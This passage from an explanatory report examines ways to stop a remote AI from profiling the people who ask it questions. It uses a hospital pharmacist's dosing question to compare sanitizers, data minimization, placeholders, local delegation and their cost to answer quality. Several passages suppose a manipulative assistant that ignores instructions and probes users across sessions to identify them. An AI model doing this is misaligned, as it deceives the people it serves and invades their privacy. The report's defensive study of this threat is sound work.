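| Sanitizer rewrites answers | Stops them | Removes guesses about the asker, but not sound advice that only some can follow | Removes odd terms, but not odd figures | Continues, with some loss of precision |
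| Only the sanitizer asks clarifying questions | Stops them | Does not stop them | Does not stop them | Clarification happens locally, and the AI's answers get longer |
| Fixed budget of linked questions | Limits them | Limits them | Does not stop them, because a mark can link one budget to the next | Ends when the budget runs out |

Reader rotation also weakens all three mechanisms, because the reaction may not be the asker's.

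In **single-question sessions**, the AI gets no direct reply to its answer. But if the answer doesn't fit, the pharmacist has to open a new session and explain the whole problem again, including the 12-hour wait for blood results. This longer message still gives the AI the pharmacist's reaction. Ending the session also can't protect someone whom the AI can identify from a single text, which Desai and colleagues showed was possible for many reviewers.

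Kaneko and colleagues measured what memory adds, averaged here over two open models. Coherence means how well a reply follows on from earlier sessions.

| Setting | Attributes inferred after 80 sessions | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sees summaries of earlier sessions | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Assistant does not see them | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Assistant sees them, but a tool anonymizes the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
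| Assistant sees them, with instructions not to state or assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Turning memory off seems to protect users very little, but in every setting the attacker read a record of all 80 sessions. Hiding old conversations from the model achieves little if the model's owner keeps them, so deleting them matters more. The sessions also allowed up to ten turns, and limiting each to one question would probably protect users better but reduce helpfulness more.

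The last row seems to offer the best tradeoff if the assistant obeys the instruction. A manipulative assistant could ignore it, so a hospital would need its own sanitizer to edit the answers.

**Rewriting answers** worked fairly well in another of Kaneko and colleagues' tests, in which a second model edited every reply over ten sessions. Among attributes that the editor left alone, 96 in 1,000 became inferable for the first time. Removing direct statements and requests for confirmation lowered this to 86, and also removing built-in assumptions lowered it to 58. In a separate test on single replies, removing all of these reduced helpfulness by only 0.02 points. A sanitizer would probably do worse against a real profiler, because the editor had a fixed list of attributes to look for and the assistant wasn't trying to probe.

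The sanitizer can remove some marks by rewriting each answer in standard terms, which would eliminate an unusual phrase such as "the renal step-down rule". It can't safely change a cut-off for kidney function, because the figure might be right. It could ask the same question in two separate sessions and flag any figure that differs, or give one stored answer to many people so that a mark identifies only the group. It should also check outgoing questions for unusual terms that came from earlier answers.

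**The sanitizer asks the clarifying questions** in place of the AI. Before sending anything, this local model asks the pharmacist which drug is involved and whether recent blood results are available. If the AI needs something else, its answer has to cover the possibilities, for example with separate advice for each level of kidney function, and the local model picks the part that applies. This suits problems with a few clear branches, but not a discussion of how to handle the boss, where each piece of advice depends on what happened after the previous one.

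A looser rule would let the AI question the sanitizer, which would decide what to disclose. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,852 cases in which a trusted model had to share some facts with a probing model and withhold others. Frontier models withheld over 99% of the protected facts, while the weakest small models leaked more than half. But the small Gemma 4 E4B scored 90.9 out of 100 for privacy and usefulness combined, close to GPT-5.4's 92.6. Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% of the protected facts but shared only 75% of those the task required. Llama also served as the probing model in the main tests, so a frontier model might extract more. The scoring counted only facts that appeared in the conversation, not what a profiler could infer from them.

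Requests for confirmation need particular care. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that AI agents talking to each other disclosed a protected value in 25.9% of turns that asked them to confirm it, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% of other turns. The sanitizer should refuse every personal question in the same words, whatever the true answer is, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users refused more often when they had something to hide, so their refusals did reveal information.

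**Capping the number of linked questions** firmly limits the chance of identifying the asker if the replies are yes or no. If the asker is one of 100,000 equally likely clinicians, ten replies have 1,024 possible combinations, so the chance of naming the asker is at most about 1% on average. With 15 replies the limit rises to 33%, and with 17 there is no limit. A free-text reply can identify the asker in the first message, so a cap on free-text exchanges can only slow the profiler down.

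A budget of ten questions would do little to protect a single secret, because most first disclosures in *When Agents Talk* came early in the conversation. It would do more against a broad profile, which takes longer to build. In Kaneko and colleagues' unedited group, the 96 in 1,000 attributes that became inferable did so only after 40 earlier sessions.

The hospital should count questions about the same problem together, even if different staff send them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) constructs cases in which no single source reveals a sensitive fact but the combined answers do. If the pharmacist and a ward nurse both ask about late blood results, separate budgets would give the profiler twice as many chances to learn about the same hospital. With a shared budget, the nurse's questions could leave none for the pharmacist, who might then have to phone a colleague on the mainland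 at 3 a.m.

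## What the answers lose

Every measure described so far withholds information from the AI, some of which would have improved the answer. The hardest case is answer-relevant personal information, meaning facts about the asker that change the correct answer. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which matters when someone wants ideas for hiking snacks but not when the same person wants a script that renames files.

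A rough test is to imagine the fact were different and ask whether the right answer would change. The table shows this test for three variants of the pharmacist's question.

| Question | Identifying fact | If the fact were different | What the sanitizer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I work on a wee island. Can we skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for over-80s?" | The island | Same answer | Delete it |
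| "My patient turned 83 on Tuesday. Which dose should she get?" | The exact age and birthday | The answer changes only at the dosing rule's cut-offs | Write "over 80" |
| "I've had a kidney transplant. Is a blood thinner safe with my anti-rejection drugs?" | The asker's own illness | Different answer | Keep the illness, but write "a patient" instead of "I" |

Replacing an exact age with an age band loses nothing the answer needs only if the bands match the cut-offs in the medical rule. If the rule has a cut-off at 80, "over 80" is enough, but "elderly" doesn't tell the AI which side of the cut-off the person is on. In the last question, writing "a patient" hides whose transplant it is, though the AI may still suspect. The transplant has to stay because the question is about it.

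No fixed list of sensitive facts is enough to decide what to remove, because a fact such as sex is irrelevant to many medical questions and decisive in others. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested the effect of removing a patient's gender, but only after excluding cases that involved conditions such as ovarian or prostate cancer, menstruation or pregnancy, which a sanitizer in a hospital would have to handle.

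### How little an answer may need

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least personal information that still gets a good answer. Their program starts with a heavily stripped question and checks the answer. If the answer isn't good enough, the program puts details back step by step, trying a vaguer form of each detail before the original.

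On everyday chatbot requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details and needed only 5.7% in their original form. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model, could do without only 19.3%. This favors stripping, because the models that are best at profiling also seem to need the fewest details.

GPT-5 also answered exam questions correctly with 96.4% of the details deleted in medicine and 98.8% in law. The medical figure is hard to take at face value because most of the deleted details were health information, and a doctor could hardly reach a diagnosis without them. The questions were multiple-choice, so the options gave hints. Zhou and colleagues also kept only questions that all nine of their models had answered correctly five times, and they warn that models may have seen test questions in training. Huang and colleagues built a medical test set from similar exam questions, and GPT-4o marked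 an average of 3.8 details in each question as decisive. That figure is probably the better guide for a real question without answer options.

The legal figure is more believable, since the deleted details were mostly names, organisations, places and dates. But the answer to a tenant's question about eviction depends on whether Scottish or English law applies, and these exam questions don't test whether the model knows which one does.

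A sanitizer also has to choose what to delete before it sees any answer, and models are bad at this. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose for the medical questions, it deleted 0.2% of the details and made nearly all the others vaguer. The search had found that GPT-4.1 could answer the questions without 97.2% of the details. A sanitizer that chose this way would preserve the quality of the answers but reveal more about the asker than necessary.

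### Keeping what the purpose requires

The asker's purpose is a better guide to what an answer loses than the type of fact removed. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed one personal statement at a time from 384 prompts that each contained five. They used a reward model, an AI trained to score answers, to compare Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies before and after each removal.

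| Detail removed | What the asker wanted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Social ties and relationships | To have a task carried out | −14.25 |
| Health | A personal conversation | −5.78 |
| Health | Analysis or reasoning | +0.12 |
| Finances | Information | +0.56 |

The scale has no natural unit, so only the comparison is informative. Some averages may also be based on few prompts, because the researchers divided the prompts among six purposes and seven types of detail. Still, removing a fact that wasn't needed for the purpose didn't make the answers worse, and may have improved them by removing a distraction.

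The effect of removing a detail also depends on what else is removed. Removing a health problem together with the interests or opinions connected to it hurt the answers more than expected from removing each separately. Other details overlap, so deleting "student" has little effect if the text still mentions studying.

*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* presents a sanitizer that uses the writer's purpose to decide what to keep. A model first identifies that purpose, such as sharing information or expressing a feeling. For each personal attribute, the model then gathers the clues that together reveal it and limits how much may remain, from almost everything to nothing. Finally, it rewrites the text, keeping or generalising the clues that serve the purpose and weakening the rest.

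On one set of Reddit-style texts, the purpose-based method lowered an attacker's accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, with a usefulness score of 0.92 out of 1. The adversarial anonymization that Staab, Vero and colleagues developed gave similar privacy (36.5%) but scored only 0.79. On a second set, the adversarial method hid more, with attacker accuracy at 33.4% compared with 41.0% for the purpose-based method, but its usefulness fell to 0.72. On the first set, the attacker inferred income about as well after the purpose-based rewrite as before. The usefulness score also measures readability and closeness to the original text, so it doesn't show whether an AI would answer the rewritten text well.

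### Placeholders and delegation

Some personal details need to appear in the answer, but the AI doesn't have to reason about them. If the pharmacist wants a letter to the boss, the sanitizer can replace the boss's name with a placeholder such as "PERSON_1" and put the name back when the draft arrives. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes local software that keeps a private table of placeholders and restores a detail only if the placeholder in the reply matches an entry and passes further checks. If the AI rewrites, invents or omits a placeholder, the software leaves that item unresolved, so the pharmacist may have to repair the letter by hand.

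Placeholders fail when the answer depends on what they hide. Nobody can say whether "DRUG_1" is safe with "CONDITION_1". Replacing the detail with a vaguer description keeps more of the meaning, but *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which compares the two approaches, finds that vaguer descriptions don't control the exposure of identifiers.

Replacing a detail with an invented one is riskier than deleting it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, when the user asked the model to carry out a task, answers scored 14 points lower with made-up health details than with the details deleted, because the model worked from a false premise. If a sanitizer changed the kidney transplant to a hip replacement, the model would confidently answer for a hip replacement patient. Made-up details did slightly better than deletion when the user wanted sympathy or a worked calculation.

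A local model can also write a less revealing prompt for a stronger remote model, then use the reply and the original request to write the final answer itself. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) call this privacy-conscious delegation in *PAPILLON*. They tested it on 237 real chatbot requests, most of which concerned job applications, finance and business, or quoted emails. An AI judge decided whether each answer was at least as good as the one ChatGPT or GPT-4 had originally given.

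| Who answers | Answers at least as good | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, with the details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone, on a local machine | 81.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, delegating to GPT-4o mini | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, delegating to GPT-4o mini | 58.0% | 39.3% |

Blanking out the details gave worse answers than not using the remote model at all. Delegation did better than the local model alone by 4 points (nine or ten requests), which could be due to chance, but it disclosed 7.5% of the details. That figure covers only explicit details such as names and employers, not what a profiler could infer from the rest.

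The local model seems to determine most of the quality of delegated answers. Li and colleagues tried four remote models, and the share of good answers ranged from 64.3% to 91.0% when the models received the full request, but only from 83.8% to 87.4% through delegation. Delegation therefore raised the weakest model's score substantially and lowered the strongest's. The loss could be larger with a current frontier model, particularly on questions that need knowledge the local model lacks. These figures are approximate, because people agreed with the AI judge's quality verdicts only 65% to 71% of the time.

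When a local model delegated a request to a remote one, it sometimes asked for something other than what the user wanted. In one case the user wanted an email rewritten, and the local model asked the remote one about cost-effective transport. More recently, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting. They gave it the lowest possible score whenever it disclosed an unneeded detail, and otherwise rewarded it for keeping the needed ones. They report that the resulting answers scored up to 10.1 points higher on usefulness, on average, than those on-device alternatives produced.

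### Asking in general and applying locally

The most promising fix is to ask the AI for a general rule, such as how anticoagulant doses change with age and kidney function. The pharmacist or a trusted local model then applies the rule to the patient, so the AI never receives the patient's details.

In Liu and colleagues' system, a local model puts the withheld facts back into the remote model's answer. How much this step helps depends on which model does it. The share of answers at least as good as the original rose by 3.5 percentage points with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, by 7 points after training for the task, and by 10 points with the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash.

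*Ask Without Telling*, in which the cloud model sees only a substitute task, reports the best result. In its running example, dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals becomes dividing computer chips among jobs. On 100 tasks that the local models could not reliably solve alone, this approach solved every part, as did sending the tasks openly. The cloud model's first guess at the real task was almost never right, whereas it was right 93% to 99% of the time when the sanitizer removed only names and numbers. The disguise took an average of 5.6 to 7.2 rounds of consultation instead of one, and used about three to five times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

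Those tasks were puzzles, budgets, code and similar problems that can be solved the same way in any setting. *Ask Without Telling* warns that the approach works poorly for questions about a particular medication, because the answer depends on the drug. For example, recasting a question about how the kidneys clear apixaban as a story about computer chips would not produce the answer. One of the "local" models was GPT-4o mini, which a hospital can't run on its own computers.

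A general answer fails when applying it takes expertise the asker lacks. A pharmacist can follow a dosing rule with four branches, but a frightened patient may not know which branch applies. A small model applying the rule might confuse two measures of kidney function that have similar names. The answer could also miss a fact that nobody thought to include in the question. If the patient takes an antifungal drug that interacts with the blood thinner, an AI that saw the whole medication list might have noticed, but an answer about age and kidneys wouldn't mention it. Applying a general answer therefore works better for experts, who can judge it, than for the people who most need advice.

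The hospital also has to keep the adapted answer away from the model that answered the question. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a protocol in which a local model holds the private documents and the cloud model receives only text the user approved. Even then, the cloud model can learn whatever the finished answer reveals. A pharmacist who pastes the adapted advice into a new chat and asks "Is this right?" gives the model details the sanitizer removed.

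### When the wording changes the advice

An answer can change even if the sanitizer keeps every relevant fact. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o alter medical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models then made three yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the patient should see a clinician. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time. Colourful language lowered its agreement by 10.1 percentage points.

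The rewrites might also have changed the medical content, so the researchers separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. These models are old, and the rewrites may affect newer ones less.

A sanitizer that replaces "Am I daft?" with neutral wording does the opposite of the colourful rewrites, so it could make the advice more reliable, though the study didn't test this. The study does suggest that a hospital should compare answers before and after rewording, even when the two questions look equivalent to a human reader.

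Rewording is most dangerous when the sanitizer misunderstands the asker. In Scottish English, "outwith" means "outside". If the pharmacist asks "Is this dose outwith the guideline?" and a small model changes it to "Is this dose within the guideline?", the pharmacist will take a correct "yes" to mean the opposite. A German speaker might write "I must not lower the dose, right?" to mean "I don't have to lower it", following the German phrase. A sanitizer that took this literally would ask whether lowering the dose is forbidden. The AI could truthfully reply that it isn't, without mentioning that this patient needs the lower dose.

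People who write in a dialect or a second language may gain the most from disguising their wording, because it is so recognisable, but their questions are also the most at risk of being distorted. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues kept mainly English prompts in their chatbot data, Wang, Taft and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers for their rewriting study, and Gourabathina and colleagues leave broader linguistic and cultural variation to future work.

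Askers who can't judge subtle English could check a short list of facts in their own language, such as "Drug: apixaban. Proposed change: no reduction. Question: is this safe?" The hospital should also count errors separately for each language group.

### Costs that a quality score misses

A single usefulness score combines losses that call for different responses. The most serious is a wrong answer caused by a change in the question's meaning, because it looks like any other answer. Users can catch this more easily if the software shows the question it actually sent beside the reply. A vague answer is less dangerous, since a pharmacist who reads "it depends on the drug" can see that the question is still open and look elsewhere.

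A local rewrite adds seconds, several rounds of consultation add more, and waiting for a batch to fill adds far more than either. The extra computing can be cheap. Delegation raised Li and colleagues' bill for the remote model from $0.063 to $0.076 for the whole test set, not counting the cost of running the local model. Staff time costs far more. If each asker spends two minutes checking the rewrite and applying the answer, a hospital network with 200 questions a day loses nearly seven hours of skilled work a day.

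The loss of accountability is harder to measure. Suppose a patient bleeds after a wrong dose. An investigator would need the pharmacist's original message, the question the sanitizer sent, the AI's reply and the advice the pharmacist finally read, because the mistake could have entered at any step. If the hospital deleted these records for privacy, nobody could tell whether the AI, the sanitizer or the pharmacist was at fault. If the AI company discovers that its model gave wrong doses for a month, it can't warn people it can't identify. It also can't trace someone who used the shared account to plan a poisoning.

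The hospital can keep all four texts in a log that the answerer never sees, under a random case number, and store the names separately. It could then warn the right staff or investigate a death. But the log would hold everything the sanitizer removed, so the hospital would have to restrict who can open it and decide how long to keep it. Someone who uses an anonymous relay from home has no such log unless they keep their own.
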